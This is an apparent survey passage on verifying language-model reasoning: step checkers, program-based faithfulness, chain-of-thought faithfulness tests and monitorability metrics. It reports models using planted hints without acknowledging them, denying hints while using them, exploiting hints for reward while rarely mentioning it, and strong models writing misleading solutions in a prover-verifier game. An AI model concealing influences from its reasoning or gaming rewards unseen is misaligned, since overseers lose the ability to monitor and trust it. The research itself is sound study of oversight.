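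The best checker in the table is o1-mini, a general-purpose model that writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict. Even so, if only 4 in 100 GSM8K solutions were faulty, its 2.1% false-alarm rate would produce about two false warnings for every four correct ones.

### Later tests and disputed labels

All the checkers in the table date from January 2025 or earlier. General-purpose models have improved greatly since then, so current ones may score much higher. Specially trained checkers seem to have improved less. In a comparison from September 2026, *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* reports that its checker beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM by 4.2% on the MATH part of ProcessBench, but that the older checker still had the best overall result.

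PRMBench (2025) is a later test built from PRM800K. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) excludes checkers trained on PRM800K when it uses PRMBench, because their training data may include the same material. PRMBench averages two F1 scores, one for chains with errors and one for correct chains, so its results are not directly comparable with those from ProcessBench.

Checkers can also lose points because they define an error differently from the benchmark. *LeanPRM* (2026) trains a checker on labels from Lean, a proof assistant, and marks the first step that lacks a justification. ProcessBench counts a missing justification only if it affects the validity of the solution. As training continued, the number of warnings before the first error marked in ProcessBench rose from 158 to 379. The researchers think the difference in definitions explains most of their checker's lower score,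 but they haven't tested this, and some of the early warnings may be ordinary false alarms. Lean labels can also be wrong. One sound step, which used the fact that x − y divides xᵐ − yᵐ, received an "incorrect" label because its Lean version cited a library theorem in a form that Lean did not accept.

Training can also bring back the tendency to approve everything. *Rectify Evaluation Preference* (2025) warns that a checker rewarded only for fully correct verdicts learns to answer "correct" too often, because approving a sound solution is easier than finding the exact step where a faulty one goes wrong. To counter this, the paper gives partial credit for recognising that a solution is wrong.

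### Program steps and prose steps

The solutions in ProcessBench, PRM800K and Ling and colleagues' experiment are all prose with equations, so the results don't show whether a model would find more errors if the same solutions were written as programs. A fair comparison would need the same problems, with the same grounding and inference errors, in both forms. It would also need to report computation errors separately, since an interpreter would remove most of them before the checker began.

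Zheng and colleagues tested models trained for programming, but only on reading prose. The 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-Coder had a higher average F1 than the general Qwen2.5 of the same size, 56.1 against 49.3. At 7 billion parameters, the coding model did far worse than the general one, with 6.7 against 32.6. Training on code evidently did not consistently improve models' ability to check prose.

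Programs allow some checks that need no trained judge. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) contrasts process reward models, which predict whether a step is right, with rules derived from the types of data that each operation accepts. If a program declared bottles and dollars as different types, such a rule could always reject subtracting 5 bottles from 288 dollars, without any labelled examples. It would still accept the program that removes five bottles from every crate, because all the types match, so a human or model reader would have to find that error.

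### Shared errors

Models learn from much of the same text, so a checker may make the same mistakes as the model that wrote the solution. Suppose the writer and the checker each misread the bottle problem 10% of the time. If their misreadings are independent, both will misread it in 1% of cases. If the checker misreads it whenever the writer does, both will misread it in 10% of cases, and the check will catch none of these errors.

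The pennies example fits this worry, but it is a single case with an ambiguous word. ChatGPT also caught 84% of the faulty GSM8K chains it had written itself, so a model can find many of its own mistakes when it checks one step at a time. The ProcessBench scores combine solutions from all twelve writers, so they can't show whether Qwen checkers are especially likely to miss errors by Qwen models.

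The source of the labels probably matters as much as the shared training. Lightman and colleagues' writer and checker both came from GPT-4, but the checker was also trained on GPT-4 mistakes that people had marked. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) trains a checker from a language model's own judgements, without labelled steps. If that model consistently accepts a certain kind of error, nothing in this training would correct it.

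A common reply is that checking is easier than solving, so even a closely related model can be useful. One of Lightman and colleagues' examples supports this. GPT-4 correctly simplified tan 100° + 4 sin 100° in only about one attempt in a thousand, yet the process reward model picked out a correct solution from 1,860 attempts. But they chose this example because it was a success, and it shows that the checker recognised a good solution, not that it could find the error in a bad one.

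The evidence on finding errors is less favourable. Zhang and colleagues report that Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solves 96.7% of GSM8K problems by majority vote over eight attempts. When prompted to check solutions on ProcessBench, again with eight votes, it named the wrong step in only 15.5% of the faulty GSM8K solutions. Some of the gap arises because naming the exact step is harder than noticing a wrong answer, which the model could often do by solving the problem itself. But the ability to solve nearly all of these problems doesn't automatically make a model a good checker. After training on human labels, the same model named the wrong step 53.1% of the time, and the version trained on filtered labels reached 72.0%.

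Even experts found solutions difficult to check when they didn't know how to solve the problem. The ProcessBench annotators hesitated so much over these cases that Zheng and colleagues gave them reference solutions. With that help, the first three experts still disagreed on 52% of the faulty Omni-MATH solutions that remained in the test.

How much easier it is to check a solution than to write one probably depends on the error. A checker can test a claimed root of an equation by substituting it, without knowing how to find the root. But if a problem says that five bottles broke in all and the writer took it to mean five in every crate, the checker has to understand the same sentence that the writer misunderstood, and there is no obvious reason why that should be easier for the checker.

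## Whether the checked steps produced the answer

Running a program, proving a step in Lean and reading a solution all test whether steps are right, but not whether the model used those steps to reach its answer, as four responses to the bottle problem show.

| | The steps led to the answer | The steps did not lead to the answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Steps correct | The model works out 96, then 91, then $273 | The model remembers $273 from its training data and adds correct working |
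| Steps wrong | The model writes 12 × 8 = 98, carries the 98 forward and answers $279 | The model writes 12 × 8 = 98, then gives the $273 it remembers |

A checker can tell correct steps from wrong ones, but a response whose correct steps produced the answer may be identical word for word to one whose correct steps did not. Sometimes a mismatch reveals that the steps did not produce the answer, as when the working leads to $279 but the model answers $273. *Faithful Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lyu, Havaldar and colleagues, 2023) shows a real case from GSM8K, in which the model answered 0 although 0 appeared nowhere in its chain of thought.

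### The argument for programs

Lyu and colleagues designed a kind of program of thought to rule out such mismatches. In the first stage, which they call Translation, a model turns the question into code with comments. Each comment asks a smaller question, lists the earlier questions it depends on and quotes the words that support it. The bottle problem might begin like this:

```python
# 1. How many bottles arrive? (independent, support: "12 crates of 8 bottles")
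received = 12 * 8
# 2. How many are left? (depends on 1, support: "Five bottles break in all")
left = received - 5
```

In the second stage, Problem Solving, a Python interpreter or another solver runs the code. The argument that the program explains the answer faithfully goes as follows:

1. The model writes the program but not the answer.
2. The solver works only from the program, and the same program always gives the same answer.
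3. The model can therefore affect the answer only through the code. If it had written 6 broken bottles instead of 5, the answer would have been $270.
4. The program therefore shows how the answer came about.

A solver derives its answer from the model's program even when the program is wrong. In one of Lyu and colleagues' examples, the model correctly answered that Karachi was part of Alexander the Great's success, but its reasoning included the claim that Pakistan contains Afghanistan and India. The explanation was still faithful, despite being false, because the solver derived the answer from it. *Logic-LM* (2023), which uses logic solvers in a similar way, guarantees faithful reasoning only if the model has formulated the problem correctly. A correct formulation matters for getting the right answer, but the solver derives its answer from the formulation whether or not it is correct.

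The guarantee applies only to the code, not to the comments a reader may rely on. It is also of little use if the program only assigns the final answer, as in `ans = 273`.

The larger gap is in the Translation stage, which Lyu and colleagues acknowledge is "still opaque". The interpreter computes the answer from the program, but this doesn't explain why the model wrote that program. One of their questions is whether a pear would sink in water. The model supplies the densities of pears and water, and the solver compares them. If the model had already reached "yes", it could give the pear a slightly higher density than it really has, and the solver would return "yes". The program would still produce the answer, even though the model had written the program to fit that answer.

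On arithmetic, older models probably didn't often settle on an answer first and then write a program to fit it. Codex got 72.3% of GSM8K problems right with Lyu and colleagues' method but only 19.6% when it answered without any reasoning, so it could hardly have known most of its correct answers before writing the programs. A model that can solve these problems without written reasoning has more opportunity to fit a program to an answer it already has, and running the program doesn't show whether it did.

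### Cutting and corrupting the steps

No interpreter connects a chain of thought to its answer, so researchers test the connection by changing the chain and seeing whether the answer changes. Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, did this with a model of 175 billion parameters on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They used four tests:

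- *Early answering* cuts the chain after each sentence and asks for the answer at that point.
- *Adding mistakes* replaces one sentence with a wrong version and lets the model continue from there.
- *Filler tokens* replaces the whole chain with dots.
- *Paraphrasing* rewords the chain while keeping its content.

In one question, 30% of an invented people own a television, and 24% of those owners have at least four. The model correctly multiplied the two percentages and chose 7.2%. When the researchers changed the 24% in its reasoning to 20%, the model calculated 6%, so it was evidently using the altered sentence. That answer was not among the options, and the model chose 4.67%.

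The chain changed the model's answer more than 60% of the time on the algebra problems in AQuA but less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions. Without reasoning, the model could already answer most of the science questions, including 96% of the easiest set, but it could answer only 28% of the AQuA problems. Dots in place of the chain did not raise accuracy, and paraphrased chains worked about as well as the originals. The chain's benefit to this model therefore seems to have come from its content, not from the extra computing time or a hidden code in the wording.

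If the answer changes after a mistake is planted in the reasoning, that is good evidence that the model used the text, but an unchanged answer is harder to interpret because the model may have noticed the mistake and corrected it. Lanham and colleagues also point out that reasoning written after the model has settled on an answer can still be faithful, though there is less reason to trust it.

### Planting a hint

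These tests can't identify an influence that the chain leaves out. To look for one, researchers put a hint in the prompt and check whether it changes the answer and whether the model mentions it. In one experiment in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023) reordered the options in the worked examples so that the right answer was always (A). This swayed the models' answers to new questions, but their explanations did not mention the pattern. In a post about the work, *Unfaithful Explanations in Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Turpin argues that a chain of thought doesn't make a model transparent because the process that writes the explanation is itself a black box. When a model writes a program instead of an explanation, the process that writes it is also a black box.

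More recent tests have used *reasoning models*, which developers train to write long chains of thought before answering. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) tested 12 such models with public weights, using 498 multiple-choice questions and six kinds of hint. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged its influence 39.7% to 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. Earlier researchers had found rates of 25% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for DeepSeek-R1.

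How often models acknowledge a hint also depends on the kind of hint. In Young's experiment, models acknowledged "sycophancy" hints 53.9% of the time and "consistency" hints 35.5% of the time. He also cites a study of logic puzzles by Cornish and Rogers, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones.

These percentages depend on what counts as an acknowledgement. Young reports that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 responses gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the models' thinking text but only 28.6% of the answer text that followed. He suggests that models recognise the hint and then suppress it. A simpler explanation is that the final answer is a summary that omits many things. Either way, someone who sees only the answer will miss the hint. *Can We Trust AI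 Explanations?* (2026) also describes earlier cases in which reasoning models denied seeing any hint while using it.

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, argue that these tests count incomplete explanations as unfaithful, when a short text can't list everything that affected a large computation. They gave three small models hints such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is" followed by an option. The usual test labelled at least 80% of the resulting chains unfaithful. But when they replaced those chains with dots, the answer often changed, in up to 60% of cases for one model and type of hint. The models were using those chains even though the chains didn't mention the hint.

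They also generated many chains for each question and estimated the chance that at least one would mention the hint. With 16 attempts and the professor hint, the chance was close to 90% for one model but below 50% for the other two. For two less conspicuous types of hint, extra attempts made little difference. They take the increase as a sign of incompleteness. That seems generous, because a model that mentions the hint in only 13% of its chains has an 89% chance of mentioning it at least once in 16 independent attempts (1 − 0.87¹⁶). A person checking an answer normally sees one chain.

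Their most useful finding for a checker is that a hint can change the answer by changing the steps in the chain, even if the chain never mentions the hint. Suppose a user suggests that the shop takes in $108, and the model then writes that five bottles broke in every crate. The chain doesn't show where the mistake came from, but it contains the mistake, so a reader who compares it with the question can reject the answer without knowing about the hint.

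### Judged and measured importance

Even if a chain of thought affects the answer, a reader may not be able to tell which steps mattered. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) compared the measured importance of each step with other models' judgments of its importance.

They measured importance by sampling. Take a solution up to just before a step, have the model finish it 50 times, and record the share of attempts, V, that end with the same answer as the original. Do the same from just after the step to get Q. The step's *advantage* is

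A = Q − V.

This resembles how *Math-Shepherd* labels steps from continuations, but Du and colleagues took more samples, always used the model that had written the solution, and mainly tracked whether the model reached its original answer again, whether or not that answer was correct.

Two steps in a solution to a geometry problem look equally important on the page but had different effects on the chance of reaching the final answer. The earlier step, about a possible error in the problem setup, had no measurable effect. After the later step, about a possible error in the coordinates of point A, the chance rose from about 52% to 94%, an advantage of 0.42.

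Du and colleagues used solutions from three Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, to 180 mathematics problems ranging from GSM8K to AIME. Each model solved each problem ten times, writing ordinary chains of thought with the separate "thinking" mode switched off. The researchers also collected solutions to some of the problems from the smallest model with thinking switched on.

Fifty samples give a noisy estimate, so they pooled neighbouring steps with similar values and looked for lasting jumps. They called a step *consequential* if they were at least 95% sure that the step had changed the probability by more than 0.1. Only about 2% of steps in the smallest model's ordinary solutions were consequential.

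Four Qwen models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, then acted as judges. Each received the question, the correct answer, the whole solution and the step, and estimated the step's advantage. The researchers also trained versions of these models, called *critics*, on measured values from other solutions.

The main score was the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarises precision as the judge selects more and more steps. *Precision* is the share of selected steps that are consequential, and *recall* is the share of consequential steps that the judge selects. Random guessing would score about 0.02. Even a perfect judge could not reach 1 because the measurements are noisy, so Du and colleagues estimated a ceiling by using half of the samples to predict the labels from the other half. The table covers the smallest model's ordinary solutions to problems from the sets that the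 critics had trained on.

| Who judged the steps | Solutions judged | Score | Estimated ceiling |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Best untrained judge | All | 0.065 | About 0.6 |
| Trained critics | Wrong final answer | 0.28–0.30 | About 0.6 |
| Trained critics | Right final answer | 0.065–0.10 | 0.51–0.64 |

The best untrained judge scored about one-ninth of the ceiling on these problems and one-sixth of it on a separate set. Training helped, but mostly with solutions that ended in a wrong answer. Of the 0.5% of steps the critics rated highest, 55% to 60% were consequential in solutions with wrong answers, close to the ceiling. In solutions with right answers, only 8% to 16% were consequential, against a ceiling of 72%.

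Part of this difference may arise because the consequential step in wrong solutions was often the one that gave the final answer, and a critic can spot that step without following the reasoning.

The researchers also combined their measure with a planted hint. They gave the smallest model, now with thinking on, 100 posts whose authors asked whether they had behaved badly. Without a hint, 58% of its responses contained at least one consequential step. When the prompt included a hint that an expert thought the author was not in the wrong, the share fell to 15%, and the model's verdict matched the expert's 95% of the time. In most cases, the hint seems to have determined the verdict before the model wrote its discussion of the post.

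A step can have a low advantage even when the answer depends on it. A model that reliably multiplies 12 by 8 will reach $273 from almost any point in the bottle solution. The multiplication then has an advantage near zero, because the model would have done it anyway. Du and colleagues make the same point about logic problems and defend their measure as a way to find steps that changed the likely outcome.

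Their results therefore show that models are poor at finding the turning points in a solution by reading it. The results are weaker evidence that the other steps did not contribute to the answer. The experiment also used fairly small models and no human readers, so a much stronger judge might do better.

### What a check is worth when the steps are unfaithful

A valid proof supports its conclusion however the author found it. If a model remembers the answer, $273, and then writes three correct steps, those steps still show that the shop takes in $273. Likewise, a mathematician who accepts the definitions and axioms in OpenAI's Lean proofs doesn't need to know whether the model found a theorem by the route in the manuscript, by guessing, or by recalling something similar.

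This defence is strongest for deductive arguments, where nothing the author left out can undo a valid proof. It is weaker for recommendations and other judgements, where a biased choice of evidence can mislead even when every sentence is true. Suppose a model recommends a supplier to the shopkeeper and gives three true reasons, but it chose that supplier because its name came first in the list. Checking the reasons would confirm all three but would not show that the model had ignored a better supplier.

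Correct steps are also poor evidence of what the model will do next. In Du and colleagues' experiment with the posts, a reader could judge the model's arguments on their merits and perhaps agree that the post's author had done nothing wrong, but would learn little from them about what the model would have decided without the expert's opinion. Without that opinion, the verdict was different in 58 of the 100 cases.

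Young cites a reasonable argument by Baker and colleagues that a chain of thought can be useful for monitoring even if it doesn't mirror the model's internal computation, as long as it tends to reveal behaviour that matters for safety. Du and colleagues cite research suggesting that reasoning tends to be faithful when the model needs it to do the task. A complicated plan is harder to hide when the model must work through it in writing than when it can answer at once.

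Young reports an experiment in which models learned in training to exploit hints for reward but mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time. A plan to cheat in a chain of thought is a good reason to investigate, but the absence of such a plan is much weaker evidence that the model is behaving well, even if every step is correct.

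## How model size changes what can be checked

Writing steps as a program or formula makes them easier to check only if the model can write one that works, and small models are less reliable at this. Large models write better programs, but they may skip steps that a weaker reader needs. The checker's size matters too, because people often use a small, cheap model to check the work of a larger one.

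### Programs from weaker models

Gao and colleagues got their main results with the strongest Codex model and repeated the GSM8K test with two weaker code-writing models, code-cushman-001 and code-davinci-001. Both were less accurate, but programs improved on chain of thought by a similar proportion in all three. A similar proportional gain gives a weaker model fewer extra correct answers. Programs raised the strongest model's score by about a tenth, and the same gain would take a model that solves 20% of the problems to only 22%.

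Gao and colleagues also tested three models that OpenAI had trained mainly on ordinary text. The weakest, text-davinci-001, got more answers right when it reasoned in prose than when it wrote programs. Programs worked better for text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, and text-davinci-003 came close to the strongest Codex model. Gao and colleagues conclude that programs help once a model can code well enough. OpenAI had not published the sizes of these models, so the experiment compares levels of coding skill, which may not increase with model size.

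One result from Google suggests that size alone is not enough to make programs more accurate than prose. Gao and colleagues report that Google's PaLM team also tried Python programs on GSM8K and got lower accuracy than the 56.9% that the 540-billion-parameter PaLM reached with prose.

These experiments measured answers, but model size also affects how well a successful run indicates correct reasoning. When a weaker model writes the program, a successful run is weaker evidence that the calculation is right. In Luo and colleagues' tests on word problems, the weaker models' programs ran about as reliably as the strongest model's, but more often did the wrong calculation.

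### Small models that write formal logic

Ramírez and Alvarez (2026), in *Resource-Aware Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning for Local Small Language Models*, tested models small enough to run on a laptop with 18 GB of memory. Their main model was Qwen3-4B, with 4 billion parameters, and they repeated some tests with Gemma-3n-E4B and Phi-4-mini-reasoning. The models had to work out the order of up to seven things, such as birds on a branch or runners in a race.

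The model doesn't have to find the order. It translates each clue into a very restricted formal language, and a solver does the rest. For a puzzle that says "the robin is to the left of the owl" and "the hawk is second from the left", the translation would be:

```text
before(robin, owl)
position(hawk, 2)
```

The solver tries every possible order (5,040 for seven things) and returns one that fits all the clues. Here it would return robin, hawk, owl. For each clue, the model also has to quote the words that support its translation.

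In the basic version of the method, a script tidies the syntax and passes the translation to the solver. The full version adds fixed repair rules. For example, if the model writes `before(owl, robin)` but quotes the sentence that puts the robin first, a rule swaps the two names. The table shows the results for 120 puzzles adapted from a public test set. Its last column gives the share of translations that completely matched a reference translation.

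| Model and method | Solver could run it (%) | Correct answer (%) | Matched the reference (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen, basic | 60.8 | 27.5 | 25.8 |
| Qwen, with repairs | 98.3 | 93.3 | 94.2 |
| Gemma, basic | 93.3 | 10.8 | 5.8 |
| Gemma, with repairs | 100.0 | 37.5 | 29.2 |

Before repairs, Gemma's translations ran far more often than Qwen's but gave fewer than half as many correct answers, so how often the translations ran was a misleading way to compare the two models' quality. The solver accepted 112 of Gemma's 120 translations, but only 13 of those led to the right order.

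The quotations weren't much help either. In all four rows, at least 98% of the clues came with a genuine quotation from the puzzle, but the basic translations contained only 48% of the required clues for Qwen and 29% for Gemma. These models could find the right sentence and still translate it wrongly, so a reader has to compare each formula with its quotation.

The repairs greatly improved Qwen's results, but the puzzles have very regular wording. Ramírez and Alvarez produced their reference translations with fixed rules and no language model, and these led to the right answer for all 120 puzzles. The repair rules may therefore be supplying much of the interpretation that the model got wrong. Ramírez and Alvarez recognise that repairs could become a hidden form of reasoning, so they fixed the rules in advance and logged every change. It is hard to imagine a similar rule for the bottle problem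 that could determine whether five bottles broke in all or in each crate.

Qwen answered 31.7% of the puzzles correctly when asked for the answer directly and 28.3% with a chain of thought. These figures are weak evidence about prose reasoning, because the prompt limited the reasoning to one short sentence and the whole response to 128 tokens, while the limit for the formal translations was at least 1,024.

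The solver helps more when the puzzles are longer. When Qwen answered directly, its accuracy fell from 65.0% with three things to order to 2.5% with seven. With the solver and repairs, it fell only from 95.0% to 92.5%. The model can translate clues for the solver one at a time, but to find the order on its own it has to keep track of all the clues at once.

In another set of puzzles, a clue can cover a whole group, such as "every data task comes before every model task". Phi struggled with this richer language, getting 18.3% right directly but only 0.8% with the basic solver and 4.2% with repairs. Qwen also did slightly better without the solver (85.0% compared with 81.7%), while Gemma improved from 40.8% to 60.8% with it. All three are small models, so their differences must come largely from something other than size, such as training.

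### Learning to write checks from a larger model

In *distillation*, developers train a smaller model on the output of a larger one. Le-Anh and colleagues' training for assertions is similar. They trained three sizes of model from one family, which makes the effect of size easier to see.

Even after training, the 7-billion-parameter model's assertions raised more false alarms than the 14-billion-parameter model's did before training. But they also rejected a larger share of the relevant faulty programs than the trained 32-billion-parameter model's assertions did. The smallest model seems to have learned to write strict conditions more easily than true ones.

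### Why a large model's steps may become hard to follow

Developers train many reasoning models by *reinforcement learning*, in which a model tries many solutions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. On mathematics problems, a script often rewards a solution for a correct final answer, whether or not anyone can follow the steps.

In *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026) argue that pressure for short solutions makes this worse. In the extreme case, a model would write down only what it can't work out internally. A strong model that can calculate 12 × 8 − 5 internally gains nothing by writing 96 and then 91, although a weaker reader may need both numbers.

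One response is to train the writer and the reader together, as Kirchner and colleagues did in 2024 with a *prover-verifier game*. As Roytburg and colleagues describe it, a strong model, the prover, produces misleading solutions meant to pass as correct, and a weaker model, the verifier, learns to reject them. Legibility in this game means how well the verifier can tell that a solution is wrong. Jose, whom they also cite, instead used an AI judge in 2025 to look for meaningless text in models' reasoning. A chain of thought could pass Jose's test because every sentence means something, but still give a verifier too little information to check it.

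*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) scores these two properties separately, each from 0 to 4. *Legibility* is whether the user can understand the text, and *coverage* is whether the text contains all the reasoning the user would need to reach the same answer. A solution to the bottle problem that consisted only of "The shop takes in $273" would get 4 for legibility and 0 for coverage. A complete solution in a language the user can't read would get 0 for legibility and 4 for coverage.

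Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model, gives the scores. Emmons and colleagues first adjusted its instructions until it gave the scores they expected on a set of hand-made examples. They then deliberately damaged other chains of thought. Encoding the text or rewriting it in an invented language reduced legibility to half the maximum or less, and removing important steps lowered coverage.

They applied the scores to the internal reasoning of five models on difficult science, mathematics and puzzle questions, including only correct answers. They argue that a model has to reason in writing to succeed on hard questions, so the text is less likely to be an explanation made up afterwards. The table gives average scores as a percentage of the maximum.

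| Model | Legibility (%) | Coverage (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.8 | 99.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 99.9 | 97.9 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 99.7 | 96.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 99.2 | 98.1 |
| Qwen3 235B | 97.3 | 95.3 |

No chain of thought scored below 2 for legibility. The judge marked some down for being repetitive or convoluted, and DeepSeek-R1 occasionally switched to Chinese. Gaps in coverage were a little more common. In some of GPT-OSS's responses, the final solution did not appear in the reasoning.

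These results are evidence against the idea that training for correct answers had already made the reasoning unreadable in 2025. But a powerful judge can easily fill in a missing step without noticing that it was missing, and the deliberate damage in the tests was much cruder than a skipped inference. The scores also don't show whether a reader could find the mistake in a faulty solution, because wrong answers were left out.

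### Giving the steps to a weaker model

Roytburg and colleagues avoid relying on a strong judge by testing whether weaker models can use the steps. They call their measure *transfer utility* and calculate it as follows:

1. A reasoning model solves a problem correctly.
2. A script cuts its solution after every third sentence.
3. At each cut, a weaker model receives the problem and the solution so far, and tries to finish it.
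4. The script records how often the weaker model gets the right answer.

If μ(x) is the weaker model's accuracy after the first x% of the steps, the score is the average over 50 points in the solution:

U = (μ(2) + μ(4) + … + μ(100)) / 50.

Suppose a weak model can't solve the bottle problem alone, and a script gives it a four-sentence solution one sentence at a time. If the model fails after the first sentence and succeeds after each of the others, the solution scores 0.75. If another solution discusses the problem for three sentences and then writes (12 × 8 − 5) × 3 = 273, the model might succeed only after the last sentence, for a score of 0.25. Both solutions are correct, but the first gives the reader more help along the way.

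The method resembles the continuations that Math-Shepherd uses to label steps, but the model that finishes the solution is chosen to be much weaker than the one that started it.

Roytburg and colleagues collected about 84,000 solutions from twelve reasoning models with public weights. The problems came from MATH, GPQA (graduate-level multiple-choice science questions) and the logic puzzles in the LSAT, the American law-school admission test. The weaker models were Phi-3-Mini, with 3.8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.2-1B, with 1 billion. The researchers left out the leading commercial models, whose developers show only summaries of the reasoning.

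The table shows the results for MATH. A number followed by B in a model's name is the model's size in billions of parameters. The last column comes from a separate test in which Phi-3-Mini read whole solutions and labeled each one correct or incorrect. It shows the share of wrong solutions that Phi-3-Mini identified on problems that most of the reasoning models had failed.

| Model | Correct answers (%) | Average length (tokens) | Transfer utility (%) | Wrong solutions caught (%) |
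| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 96 | 581 | 34.7 | 34.9 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 94 | 748 | 35.9 | 52.0 |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 93 | 2,164 | 60.0 | 73.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 90 | 2,377 | 43.0 | 80.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 89 | 2,092 | 41.6 | 83.5 |
| Magistral-Small | 85 | 684 | 34.2 | 53.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 85 | 3,456 | 54.9 | 81.0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 84 | 610 | 40.1 | 75.0 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 83 | 593 | 39.1 | 71.5 |
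| OpenReasoning-32B | 81 | 4,471 | 57.7 | not given |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-32B | 79 | 1,318 | 40.6 | 82.5 |
| QwQ-32B | 40 | 1,311 | 52.8 | 84.5 |

GPT-OSS-120B had the most correct answers and the second-lowest transfer utility. In Emmons and colleagues' test, it scored 99.7% for legibility and 96.7% for coverage. The two tests used different problems, but the results suggest that a solution that looks complete to a strong reader can still be of limited use to a weak one.

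### Whether stronger models write less usable steps

Roytburg and colleagues conclude that the most accurate models write some of the least usable steps. In the table, this holds for the two GPT-OSS models. Kimi-K2-Thinking is a clear exception, with the third-highest accuracy and the highest transfer utility. Magistral-Small has the lowest transfer utility, though its accuracy is in the middle of the group.

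Their main statistical evidence is a correlation of −0.39 between accuracy and transfer utility, calculated from 36 results, one for each model on each test. A correlation of −1 would mean that the most accurate model always had the least usable steps, and 0 would mean no relationship.

Combining the tests creates part of this correlation. On average, the models were more accurate on MATH than on GPQA (83% compared with 50%), but transfer utility was higher on GPQA (55% compared with 45%), probably in part because a weak model can sometimes guess the answer to a multiple-choice question. These differences between the tests would produce a negative correlation even if accuracy and transfer utility were unrelated within each test.

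The correlation, calculated separately for each test from the published figures, is about −0.25 on MATH, −0.13 on GPQA and −0.06 on the LSAT. With only twelve models, none of these can be distinguished from zero. Roytburg and colleagues give a narrow margin of error for their −0.39 (−0.42 to −0.36), but it reflects the large number of solutions, not the small number of models. The evidence that stronger models generally write less usable steps is therefore weak.

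Parameter count also made little difference within a family of models. On MATH, transfer utility for the smaller and larger models was 39.1% and 40.1% for Gemma, 35.9% and 34.7% for GPT-OSS, and 41.6% and 43.0% for Qwen3. Across all three tests, the two sizes never differed by more than about four points, and neither was consistently ahead. (One table in the paper lists 48.5% for Qwen3-4B on MATH, which would put the smaller Qwen3 model ahead as well.) Families differed much more, by up to 26 points on MATH.

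### Small models as checkers

Transfer utility measures how well a weak model can continue a correct solution, but a checker has to notice when a solution is wrong. Roytburg and colleagues tested this ability to notice errors with three small models. Some of the wrong solutions were the reasoning models' own. Others were correct solutions in which Gemini 2.5 Pro had planted a mistake and carried it through to the answer.

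The table shows *balanced accuracy*, the average of the share of wrong solutions rejected and the share of correct ones accepted. Guessing would give about 50%.

| Checker | MATH, planted (%) | MATH, own errors (%) | LSAT, planted (%) | LSAT, own errors (%) | GPQA, planted (%) | GPQA, own errors (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 40.0 | 50.1 | 55.9 | 58.0 | 52.2 | 52.0 |
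| Phi-3-Mini (3.8B) | 86.5 | 79.3 | 64.6 | 83.0 | 56.9 | 54.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B | 85.2 | 70.4 | 65.1 | 81.4 | 54.4 | 51.2 |

Llama, the smallest checker, was close to guessing throughout, or worse. But OLMo, with nearly twice as many parameters as Phi, did no better than Phi on MATH and did worse on the models' own errors. Skill at solving problems doesn't explain the differences either, since each checker solved only about 21% of the MATH problems on its own. Phi, unlike Llama, could therefore judge many solutions that it could not have produced, which fits the view that checking is easier than solving.

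None of the three could check the science questions. Roytburg and colleagues think this is because many steps in those solutions depend on facts that a small model hasn't learned and can't derive from the text. A more complete explanation wouldn't necessarily help. If a step gives the wrong value for a physical constant, the checker can't catch the error unless it has learned the right value.

On MATH, Phi was better at judging solutions by models with higher transfer utility. *Precision*, the share of its warnings that were justified, correlated most strongly with transfer utility, at 0.90 for planted errors and 0.87 for the models' own errors. For planted errors in the LSAT puzzles, precision again rose with transfer utility, but the share of errors caught did not. On GPQA, the relationship disappeared after adjusting for solution length. Usable steps seem to reduce false alarms more reliably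 than they help a checker find errors.

The most worrying comparison is within GPT-OSS, where Phi caught 52.0% of the smaller model's own wrong solutions but only 34.9% of the larger one's. When Gemini planted the errors, the rates were almost equal, at 75.2% and 77.2%. A stronger model's own mistakes may be more convincing. The gap could also arise because the two models failed on different sets of problems, and the larger one's failures were probably on harder ones. The other two families show no clear fall with size (71.5% and 75.0% for Gemma, 83.5% and 80.5% for Qwen3).

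A larger reader may have an advantage when it belongs to the same model family as the writer. When Roytburg and colleagues gave the partial solutions to Qwen2.5-14B instead of Phi, transfer utility on a set of MATH problems rose by 33 points for models built on Qwen and by 24 points for the others. A shared style probably makes the steps easier to continue. This experiment doesn't show whether a shared style also makes errors easier to find, and a closely related reader may be more likely to repeat them.

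### Separating size from training and length

Longer solutions tended to have higher transfer utility, with a correlation of 0.83 on MATH. This is partly a result of how transfer utility is measured, since the first half of a 4,000-token solution gives the weak model far more material than the first half of a 600-token one. Roytburg and colleagues adjusted the scores for length and report that the new ranking agreed well with the old one, with a correlation of 0.73 across the three tests combined. The correlation was 0.80 on the LSAT but only 0.41 on MATH and 0.44 on GPQA, so a good part of the ranking on those last two tests may reflect length.

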